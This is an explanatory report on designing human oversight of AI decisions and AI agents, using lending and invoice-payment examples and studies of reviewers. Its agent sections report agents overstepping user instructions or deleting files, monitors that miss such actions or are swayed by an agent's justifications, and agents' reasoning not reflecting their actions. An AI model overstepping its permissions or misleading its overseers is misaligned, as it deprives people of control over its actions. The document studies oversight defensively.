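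The positive figure is very uncertain. It comes from 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be a loss. The negative figure comes from 148 results, with an interval of −0.48 to −0.11. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, and those that offered it may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that are easier to learn. The direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, but they say that only experiments can establish the cause. The lender has good reason to try feedback, but shouldn't count on a gain of this size.

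### Counting the same evidence twice

Radiologists seem to misuse AI advice even when they take it seriously. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists assessed cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. On average, the contextual information improved their performance but the AI predictions didn't. Yet the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, Moehring told Wharton Human AI Research.

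Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent, although both were often based on the same image.

Suppose one patient in five with certain symptoms has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. A doctor sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without. Multiplying the odds by four makes them even, a probability of 50%. The AI bases its estimate on the same shadow and also reports 50%. If the doctor treats that estimate as independent evidence, they multiply the odds by four again and get 80%. The right answer is still 50%, because the shadow is the only evidence.

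Now suppose the doctor also underweights the AI, and only doubles the odds because of its prediction. That gives 67%, which is too high if the AI used only the shadow. If the AI had used separate evidence of the same strength, such as a blood test, the right answer would be 80%, and 67% would be too low. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would help in the second case but do harm in the first, so they need to know what evidence the AI used.

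At the lender, an officer who worries about an applicant's card debt may take a low score as confirmation, even if the score is low because of that same debt and so confirms nothing. Showing the score alongside the facts the model used would at least let the officer check. Moehring suggests the more radical remedy of training the AI on information the person doesn't already have. In some cases, such an AI can lead to better joint decisions even if it is slightly less accurate.

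### Reviewers who resist the model can still discriminate

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, professionals followed a fair system no more than an unfair one, which shows that automation bias isn't the only danger. The experiment, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, began with 528 people in Italy and Germany adding up numbers for five minutes and playing a game in which they could return borrowed money. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to "hire" or "lend to". Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done.

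Some of the professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic contributed to the grade. The researchers also told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed neither model closely. They chose the applicant with the higher overall grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two steps apart. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the models did influence participants. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. Participants also tended to favour Germans, and the fair model didn't correct that.

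Under the payment scheme, most participants would have earned more by following either model completely. The generic model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, so a participant who ignored it for the sake of fairness could expect to lose money. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what people do when their employer rewards fairness, but it is realistic for loan officers whose bonus depends only on repayments.

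The warning about discrimination evidently didn't stop it, so the lender can't rely on awareness training alone. Its monitoring of refusal rates across groups has to cover the officers' final decisions as well as the model's recommendations. Participants also asked for guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers this guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

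### Judge the case before seeing the answer

Seeing the AI's answer may anchor reviewers to it, so an obvious remedy is to have them commit to their own view first. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think the case through. Evidence that clinicians defer more when they see the AI's answer first supports the idea, but two recent experiments that directly compared the two orders found no overall benefit from judging first.

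In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers call all the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its answers to get steadily worse. It correctly classified nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture on the screen also didn't match the sound.

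Half of the participants saw the system's answer first. The others gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the system's answer and could revise theirs. Across both groups, accuracy with the AI fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Judging first didn't help overall, and on the last ten recordings, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

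The group that judged first lost accuracy when it revised its answers. Participants' first answers were about as good at the end as at the beginning, but they then changed correct ones to match the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgement had fallen sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

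The last ten recordings were an extreme test because the system was wrong on every one. With only two possible answers, it disagreed with every correct first answer and agreed with every wrong one, so anyone who switched to the system's answer went from right to wrong. The groups had 24 people each and differed by little more than one recording per person on these ten. The result is therefore better evidence that judging first fails to protect people from a broken system than that it makes them perform worse.

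The other experiment used an AI system that worked well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US clinicians use a customised version of GPT-4 to diagnose patients described on paper. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% if they gave their own first. Those who used only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. However, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

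Everett and colleagues also noticed the AI anchoring on the clinician's diagnoses. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. If the lender uses a language model that reads officers' notes, the model should assess the application before it receives the notes.

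Revising a first answer can also help a lot when the AI is accurate. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and then saw an AI system's diagnosis. They corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Nobody saw the AI's diagnosis first, so the study doesn't show that the order made a difference. But counting both kinds of change was possible only because the first answers had been recorded.

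That record may be the best reason for the lender to have officers judge first, because it shows what they think without the model. When an officer and the model disagree, a colleague, rather than the same officer, could choose between the two recommendations without knowing which came from the model. This arrangement is untested, but it avoids the step where the doctors went wrong.

Having reviewers judge first needn't be expensive. Among Everett's participants who followed the instructions, judging first took 92 seconds longer per case. For the lender's 1,000 uncertain cases, this adds about 26 hours a month, or roughly €1,000 at the rate in the earlier costing. The model is wrong in 200 of these cases and each error costs €2,000, so raising the detection rate by one percentage point would save €4,000. The extra time would therefore pay for itself if it raised the detection rate by just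 over a quarter of a point, not counting the cost of the colleague who settles disagreements.

### Show when the model is uncertain

Showing a loan officer the probability of repayment, rather than only "refuse", distinguishes an applicant with a 5% chance of repaying from one who just missed the cut-off. This should help the officer decide which cases to examine more closely, but in the meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Moehring also reports that the radiologists' double-counting was harmful when the AI was uncertain. A doctor who mistakes an uncertain prediction for independent support becomes more confident than the evidence justifies.

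The kind of accuracy figure shown to reviewers also matters. A trial listed by Clinical Trials Finder displays ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical datasets above each recommendation, to give physicians realistic expectations. An average can help someone who assumes the AI is never wrong, but it doesn't show how reliable the AI is in a particular case. The advertised 96% may also have misled Schlicker's participants once the system began to fail. The lender would do better to show how often the model has recently been wrong about similar applicants, and to keep that figure up to date.

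No such figure will flag every error. If an applicant has entered a monthly salary as annual income, the model may give a wrong answer with high confidence. An automatic comparison of the stated income with the payslip would catch the mistake.

Where the model's predictions are little better than guesses, the lender could show no recommendation. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians did better with no prediction than with a wrong one, although they still seemed to infer something from the absence of a prediction. The lender should therefore explain on the officer's screen that no recommendation appears when the model can't make a reliable one, and that this doesn't count against the applicant.

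### Explain what the reviewer can check

Explanations often help less than expected because they make an answer more convincing whether or not it is right, as in the antidepressant experiment cited by the EDPS. More detailed explanations don't necessarily solve this. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people checked factual claims with an AI system whose intermediate steps and supporting documents they could inspect. The 233 participants put some effort into these steps and didn't follow the system blindly, but they were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the AI alone.

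Columbia University's article suggests that physicians use an explanation to check their own thinking, whereas lay people and less experienced clinicians are more likely to adopt its reasoning as their own. This is a reason to give explanations to reviewers who could decide the case without them, and to show the explanations after the reviewer has formed a view.

An explanation is also more useful when it helps the reviewer check the decision instead of defending it. Suppose the lender's screen says "Refused because of low affordability". The officer can agree or disagree, but can't easily find out whether it is true. If the screen says "Refused because annual income is €3,200" and shows the payslip alongside, the officer can see within seconds that €3,200 is the monthly salary, which would overturn the refusal.

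This also eases Cachon's incentive problem, since he expects results to improve when inspection is made quicker or easier. If a clear display cuts the effort of a careful check from €5 to €1, the bonus needed with the 4% model falls from €250 to €50. However, an officer doing a quick check may verify the facts on the screen without asking what is missing from it, so the full file must still be easy to access.

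### Be sparing with deliberate delays

The lender could disable the "approve" button for 30 seconds, so that nobody can agree before they have had time to read. There is little direct evidence that this works. A delay gives officers time to think, but they may not use it. The Everett trial's results are not encouraging, because the clinicians who went first took longer and scored no better, though they spent the extra time writing down a diagnosis rather than waiting.

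A 30-second delay on all 10,000 applications would take up 83 hours of officers' time a month. Conscientious officers don't need the delay, and careless ones will learn to wait it out. Holding a case back makes more sense when something useful will happen in the meantime. For example, if an officer doubts that an applicant really has a new job, the lender can hold the decision until the employer replies.

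### Tell reviewers how their cases turned out

Feedback is one of the more promising options in the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they had no way of knowing whether they or the AI had been right. Feedback is also one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, which here means knowing which of the model's answers to doubt. Cachon and Moehring both consider this skill especially valuable. A radiologist who knows which conditions the AI reads well can leave those to the AI and concentrate on the rest.

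Repayment gives officers slow and incomplete feedback, but the lender can report some results sooner, such as whether the employer confirmed a job, whether the payslip matched the form, and whether an applicant won an appeal. Officers can use these results to check whether the facts were right. The results don't show whether the applicant will repay, but factual errors are the kind that officers are best placed to catch.

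An officer's own cases may also mislead them about how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong in 4% of cases, an officer has a 66% chance of seeing no errors in ten files and a 13% chance of seeing none in 50. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 50 is 61%. Feedback on a run without errors would build the same trust that misled the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. The lender should therefore share the errors found by the whole team, and say how rare they are so that officers don't start to distrust every score. It should also show officers the correct decisions they wrongly overrode, or they will learn only to override more.

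### Give the person and the model different things to judge

In all of these designs, the person judges the same question as the model and then decides whether to trust their own answer or the model's. Over 95% of the human–AI systems in the meta-analysis left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's output. The alternative is to divide the task between the person and the AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar describes the present arrangement as "stuck between distrust and dependence", and that he and Eric Topol want radiologists and AI systems to have clearly separate roles.

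*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a study of chest X-rays, suggests why separation might help. When radiologists worked without AI, a patient's clinical history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most informative. When they saw the AI's prediction alongside the history, this relationship reversed. The AI had no access to the history, so this was the information the radiologists were there to add.

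Direct evidence for dividing the work is still thin. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two alone, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a large loss or a large gain. There is firmer support for combining independent human and AI judgements statistically instead of in somebody's head. Berger and colleagues note that this is well known to outperform either judgement alone. A formula can also avoid counting the same information twice if its designers measure how far the two judgements overlap.

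At the lender, the model could estimate the risk from the recorded data while an officer, who doesn't see the score, looks into what the data leaves out. For a self-employed applicant, the officer might ring two of the applicant's customers and rate how secure the next six months' orders are. A formula fitted to the lender's earlier loans then combines the rating with the score. The officer isn't anchored by the score and, by rating only the orders, can't count the card debt twice. The officer also has a reason to pay attention, because nobody else is assessing the orders.

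If the formula's result goes straight to the applicant, the decision may legally count as solely automated, because the officer has contributed a fact but hasn't decided anything. To avoid this, an officer with full authority has to consider the combined result before it takes effect, but that officer will again see an answer on the screen before forming a judgement. The reviewing officer should preferably not be the one who rated the orders, and should see both assessments and the evidence for them on the same page.

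## Oversee AI agents that act in many steps

A loan officer who reviews an AI recommendation has one decision to judge, and can judge it before the bank replies to the applicant. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one task, and many take effect immediately. If somebody had to approve each action, the agent would save little work and the approver would probably stop reading the requests. An organisation therefore has to decide beforehand which actions an agent may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden.

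### What changes when the system acts

An agent has many chances to make a mistake. If it gets each action right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 actions without a mistake. Mistakes also spread to later actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a made-up inventory figure that leads an agent to order far too much or too little.

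Checking only the final result can miss mistakes an agent makes along the way. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it. While writing a sound report, an agent might delete a file that somebody else needed.

Nobody can check everything in the record of a long task, which includes the agent's reasoning, the tools it chose, its commands and the replies it got. Daniel Vaughan (2026) summarises OpenAI's figures on the use of its coding agent, Codex. In May 2026, 70.2% of individual users gave it tasks estimated to take an hour or more. In one week in June, the heaviest 1% of users inside OpenAI ran agents for a combined total of at least 71 hours a day each, with several running at once. Someone who spent an eight-hour day checking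 that work would have less than seven minutes for each hour of it. OpenAI's staff are not typical users, and The Next Web notes that the company has a financial interest in these numbers.

The person overseeing an agent is often the one who wants the task done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a user who pursues their own goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy and trying to foresee side effects. A second person is seldom involved. In a study of code changes proposed by agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, summarised by Daniel Vaughan (2026), a single developer both reviewed the agent's work and committed it to the project in 78.9% of cases.

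### The case that agents wear down their overseers

Coding agents have commonly asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that present agents also wear down the abilities people need to oversee them. Judging a risky action takes slow, deliberate thought, but a stream of routine requests trains people to answer quickly, and they don't easily switch in the middle of a task. As the agent does more of the work, the user also knows less about the state of the project and gets less practice at the job.

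Developers often train their models on user feedback, including approvals. A tired user's approval counts as much as a careful user's, so training may favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans that are easy to approve without much thought. These would make the next user less careful, and the cycle would repeat.

The most relevant evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with experienced developers who supervise coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, and found even simple problems hard to fix. Other evidence is less direct. One early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from overseeing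 an agent. The training cycle is a plausible hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential problem rather than one that anybody has measured.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is already running. This shows that adapting is harder, but not that people can't do it.

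### What users do when an agent asks

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure doesn't prove that users tire of checking requests, since most requests are probably harmless. The article also describes an experiment that gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

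An automated check, in which a separate AI model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It missed six that the testers caught, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so real users may do better. Anthropic also sells the product and was explaining why it would replace most requests with the automated check. Still, Mitchell and colleagues would predict the decline during a session, and a careful user would have to do far better than these testers to match the check.

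Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns (periods when the agent works without stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching and stepping in. It concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

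The interruptions are weaker evidence of oversight than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. None of these figures measures how many harmful actions users stopped.

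### Do better agents need fewer approvals?

OpenAI's researchers go furthest in disagreeing with Mitchell and colleagues. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) want agents that people can eventually trust with the same permissions as employees. For now, they let Codex act freely inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and a second AI agent reviews any action that would cross the boundary.

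In an example of 10,000 actions from the company's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under the old arrangement, taking two hours in total at ten seconds per request. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Three interruptions are easier to take seriously than 720, but these figures don't show whether users judge the three well. The automated reviewer also makes mistakes. In tests on invented cases where an agent overstepped its instructions, the reviewer refused about 90% of the actions. Anthropic reports that its own check missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped instructions, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says the check is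 no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

Better agents don't necessarily cause less harm in total. If an agent makes half as many errors per action but people let it take four times as many actions, the number of errors doubles. People may also still have to step in often if they give better agents harder tasks. Anthropic found that users interrupted Claude Code more often as tasks became more complex, and that the agent asked them for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

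Both sides agree that approving every step works badly, but they disagree about how much human attention the remaining decisions need. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limits on what an agent may do alone, automated checks before human review, and grouping related actions so a person can judge them together. An organisation can adopt all of these without knowing how good agents will become.

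### Sort the actions before the agent starts

Oversight should begin with a list of everything the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions rather than its instructions. An agent with a tool for editing the customer database can edit it, even if nobody meant it to. No list can be complete for an agent that operates a computer as a person would, by clicking and typing, so that agent needs an account that can reach only a few systems.

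The next step is to sort the agent's actions by how easily somebody can undo them, how many people or systems they reach, and how much harm a mistake would do. Whether an action can be undone depends on its consequences as well as the software. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but if it sends a customer a wrong offer, it may have committed the company to that offer. Anthropic's study of how people use agents estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, although an AI model classified them and often couldn't see what happened afterwards.

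The software company Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, sorted the requests to its IT helpdesk by scoring each type on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

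Dayos classes the first group as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't make somebody forget a confidential file they have read. Requests for access to sensitive files belong in the second group.

The sorting leads to four rules:

- **Allow** actions that change nothing, or that stay inside a sandbox.
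- **Log** actions that change something but are easy to undo, and have a person check a sample.
- **Ask** before actions that are costly, hard to undo or unusual for this agent.
- **Forbid** actions whose worst outcome is unacceptable, and any change to the agent's own permissions.

The organisation should enforce these rules in the software around the agent. An agent may fail to follow the instruction "never delete records", but it can't delete them if its account lacks permission. IMDA also recommends refusing actions by default when the approver can't be reached or when no rule covers a new kind of action.

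Checking logs is tedious, so the organisation has to design that job too. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, but no change to the interface removed that doubt. The university used their feedback to update the assistant only once during the study. An organisation should tell its log reviewers what it changed because of their reports.

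### Approve the plan, and check it against other evidence

For a long task, a person can approve a plan at the start and then approve only the consequential actions within it. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Users see a plan while it is still easy to change course, and they can edit it instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

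The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the agent would do what its plan described, which is risky because it may not. An approved plan should therefore set limits that the software can enforce, such as which folders the agent may change and how much it may spend. The agent should have to ask for approval again before it goes beyond them.

Approvers also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language before it asks for approval. In an example that IMDA reproduces, it describes a database backup and says the original database will not change. The explanation makes the command easier to understand, but the approver still needs to verify that the database will not change. A better approval screen would also show, from a source other than the agent, that the agent's account can only read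 the database.

Anthropic applied the same principle to its automated check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence it. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the check was worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user wanted. IMDA likewise warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

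Finally, somebody needs a way to stop the agent and undo its work. Stopping it halfway can cause problems, for example if it has cancelled an old order but not yet placed the new one. The record must therefore show which actions the agent has completed, and staff should practise restoring the earlier state before they rely on it. If an action can't be undone, a delay before it takes effect may give staff time to cancel it.

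### An agent that pays supplier invoices

Suppose the lender uses an agent to handle the 2,000 invoices it receives from its suppliers each month. The agent reads each invoice, finds the matching order and delivery record, enters the invoice in the accounts and schedules the payment. The bank sends all scheduled payments at 4 p.m., and staff can cancel them until then.

| Action | Can the lender undo it? | Rule |
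|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and delivery records | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Enter an invoice in the accounts | Yes | Log, and check a sample |
| Schedule a matching payment of up to €1,000 to an account already on file | Yes, until four o'clock | Log, with a limit of €30,000 a day in total |
| Schedule a larger payment, or one that doesn't match the order and delivery | Yes, until four o'clock; after that, often not | Ask |
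| Email a supplier to dispute an invoice | No | Ask |
| Change a supplier's bank details or the agent's own limits | Too late if money has gone to the wrong account | Forbid |

If the agent takes eight actions for each invoice, a person who spends 30 seconds approving each of the 16,000 actions would need 133 hours a month. Suppose that under these rules a person reviews only the 300 payments that exceed the limit and another 100 that fail to match. Spending five minutes on each, ten times as long, would take 33 hours a month.

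The €1,000 limit is the payment size at which an approval saves as much as it costs. An approval takes five minutes, which costs about €3.33 at the rate the lender pays its loan reviewers. Suppose 1% of payments are mistakes, the approver catches half of them, and the lender would otherwise recover a third of the money. Requiring approval for a payment of amount *A* then saves 0.01 × 0.5 × ⅔ × *A* on average, or *A*/300, which equals €3.33 when *A* is €1,000. Asking for more approvals can make each one less worthwhile by tiring the approver. If the approver were so tired that they caught only one mistake in ten, approval would pay for itself only above €5,000.

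The daily limit of €30,000 restricts how much the agent can pay out if it repeats a mistake. The 1,600 payments the agent schedules on its own average €300 each, which comes to about €24,000 a day over 20 working days. If a fault made it pay every small invoice twice, its payments would soon reach the limit. The payment system would then refuse the rest and alert the finance manager, who could suspend the agent's access and cancel the day's payments before four o'clock.

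Suppose a supplier bills the lender for €940,00, with a comma as the decimal mark, and the agent reads this as €94,000. The amount is far above the limit, so a person has to approve it. If the request contains only the agent's summary, "office furniture, €94,000", the approver may accept it. If the accounting system also shows the original invoice beside the order for €940, the approver can see the mistake at once. The approver should not be the manager who ordered the furniture. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same separation for agents in general, so that nobody oversees an output they would benefit from approving.

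Some mistakes will pass every check. If the warehouse recorded ten chairs when only eight arrived, the invoice for ten will match, and the agent will pay it. A monthly sample would catch this only if somebody counted the chairs.

According to another IMDA case study, the company Terminal 3 uses similar limits for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps its total transfers at base salaries plus a margin. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits and records the attempt. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, because a separate secure system holds them and does the calculations. The case study describes how the limits are built but gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well they work.

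### What official guidance recommends

Singapore published its agentic AI framework in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. The May 2026 version states that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. It calls for human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually, such as by choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users can add their own limits. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and for high-risk actions the organisation can require the approver to write down a reason.

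Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took a similar position in joint guidance, which the American agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want people to approve high-impact actions, and they want organisations to strictly restrict agents' privileges and introduce agents in stages. An organisation could introduce the invoice agent in stages by setting its limit at €100 for the first month and raising it only if the samples contain few mistakes.

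In its guidance of 18 February 2026, Spain's data protection authority includes a "rule of 2" for judging an agent's design instead of its individual actions. As Freshfields explain it, an agent shouldn't do all three of the following without human oversight: process input from untrusted sources, access sensitive data, and act autonomously. The rule is quick to apply and can reveal a danger that classifying actions one at a time would miss, because each action may look harmless by itself. But an agent that meets only two of the conditions can still do serious damage, for example by deleting records that aren't sensitive.

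The UK's Competition and Markets Authority focuses on results. According to Reed Smith, the regulator expects businesses whose agents deal with consumers to have people regularly review how the agents handle matters such as prices, refunds and complaints, and to correct problems promptly. These reviews would catch an agent that keeps wrongly refusing refunds, but only after some customers have lost money.

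The invoice agent meets the Singaporean and joint guidance fairly well, because a person approves its largest payments. The Spanish rule is harder to satisfy. Invoices come from outside the lender, some contain the bank details of self-employed suppliers, and the agent schedules small payments by itself. Depending on what counts as sensitive data, the agent may combine all three risks in the 1,600 payments that nobody approves. The lender could have a person check the day's list before four o'clock, or keep the bank details in a separate system, as Terminal 3 does. Separating the bank details is probably safer, because a daily list of 80 routine payments is the kind of request that people learn to approve without reading.

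## Equip the reviewers and test whether they catch errors

Every form of oversight, including the approval of an agent's largest payments, depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. The lender's costing assumed that officers catch half of the model's errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct decisions. The lender has to give its officers what they need to do the job, and then measure both rates.

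### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions. The lender examples are invented.

| Condition | What it means at the lender | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | The officer can turn a refusal into an approval before the letter goes out | A manager who forbids overrides |
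| Access to the facts | The officer can see the payslip and knows where the model tends to go wrong | Too little time, or a screen that shows only the score |
| Self-control | The officer is alert enough to choose an action and carry it out | Exhaustion, or work so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | The officer wants to prevent wrong decisions | A bonus that depends only on repayments |

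Reviewers may be unable to override an algorithm in practice even when the rules allow it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were officially allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

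The organisation is also partly responsible for reviewers' self-control. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show. American investigators blamed the driver's distraction, but also found that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers' attention on the road.

Even conscientious people can end up with the wrong intentions when their duties conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfair selection. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Holding reviewers accountable by making them explain each override may make them more careful, but it may also discourage justified overrides.

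Sterz and colleagues think the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An officer who lacks even one of them would serve only as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a wrong refusal without deserving it.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is more practical. EU institutions can use it to assess their own oversight, and most of it would suit a lender equally well:

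- **Authority.** The job description states that reviewers may override the system. They can also "stop the line", which means halting the whole system if they suspect a widespread fault.
- **No penalty.** Nobody suffers for stopping the system. After a failure, the organisation looks for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat.
- **Time.** Each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during reviews. Those who make high-stakes or distressing decisions get breaks to recover.
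- **Training.** Reviewers practise on known failures and learn about automation bias. Senior managers are trained in oversight as well.

Training should also cover managers, who are easy to overlook but usually set the workload. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each file can review 28 files in seven hours. If a manager expects 60 in the same time, the officer has seven minutes for each, whatever the training recommended.

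Meeting these conditions should help, but it doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge but leave open how much that is, because it varies with the task. The EDPS recommends tracking the error detection rate but sets no minimum. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of UK organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking, but neither figure measures whether the checks found errors.

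### Reviewers may lose the skill they need

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described industrial plants where machines do the routine work and people stay on for emergencies. Operators who no longer run the process get out of practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

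Bainbridge also thought that people who monitor automated plants rely on skills they learned by running the plants manually, and that their successors won't have those skills. Similarly, the lender's present officers used to decide every application, but somebody it hires next year will never have done so.

A trial with software engineers suggests what the new officer might miss. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that Anthropic's researchers gave 52 engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz about the task afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in the code, the skill a reviewer needs most. A single task can't show how either group would do after a year at work.

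The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopies in Poland. Four centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths in the bowel during the examination, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after the system was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

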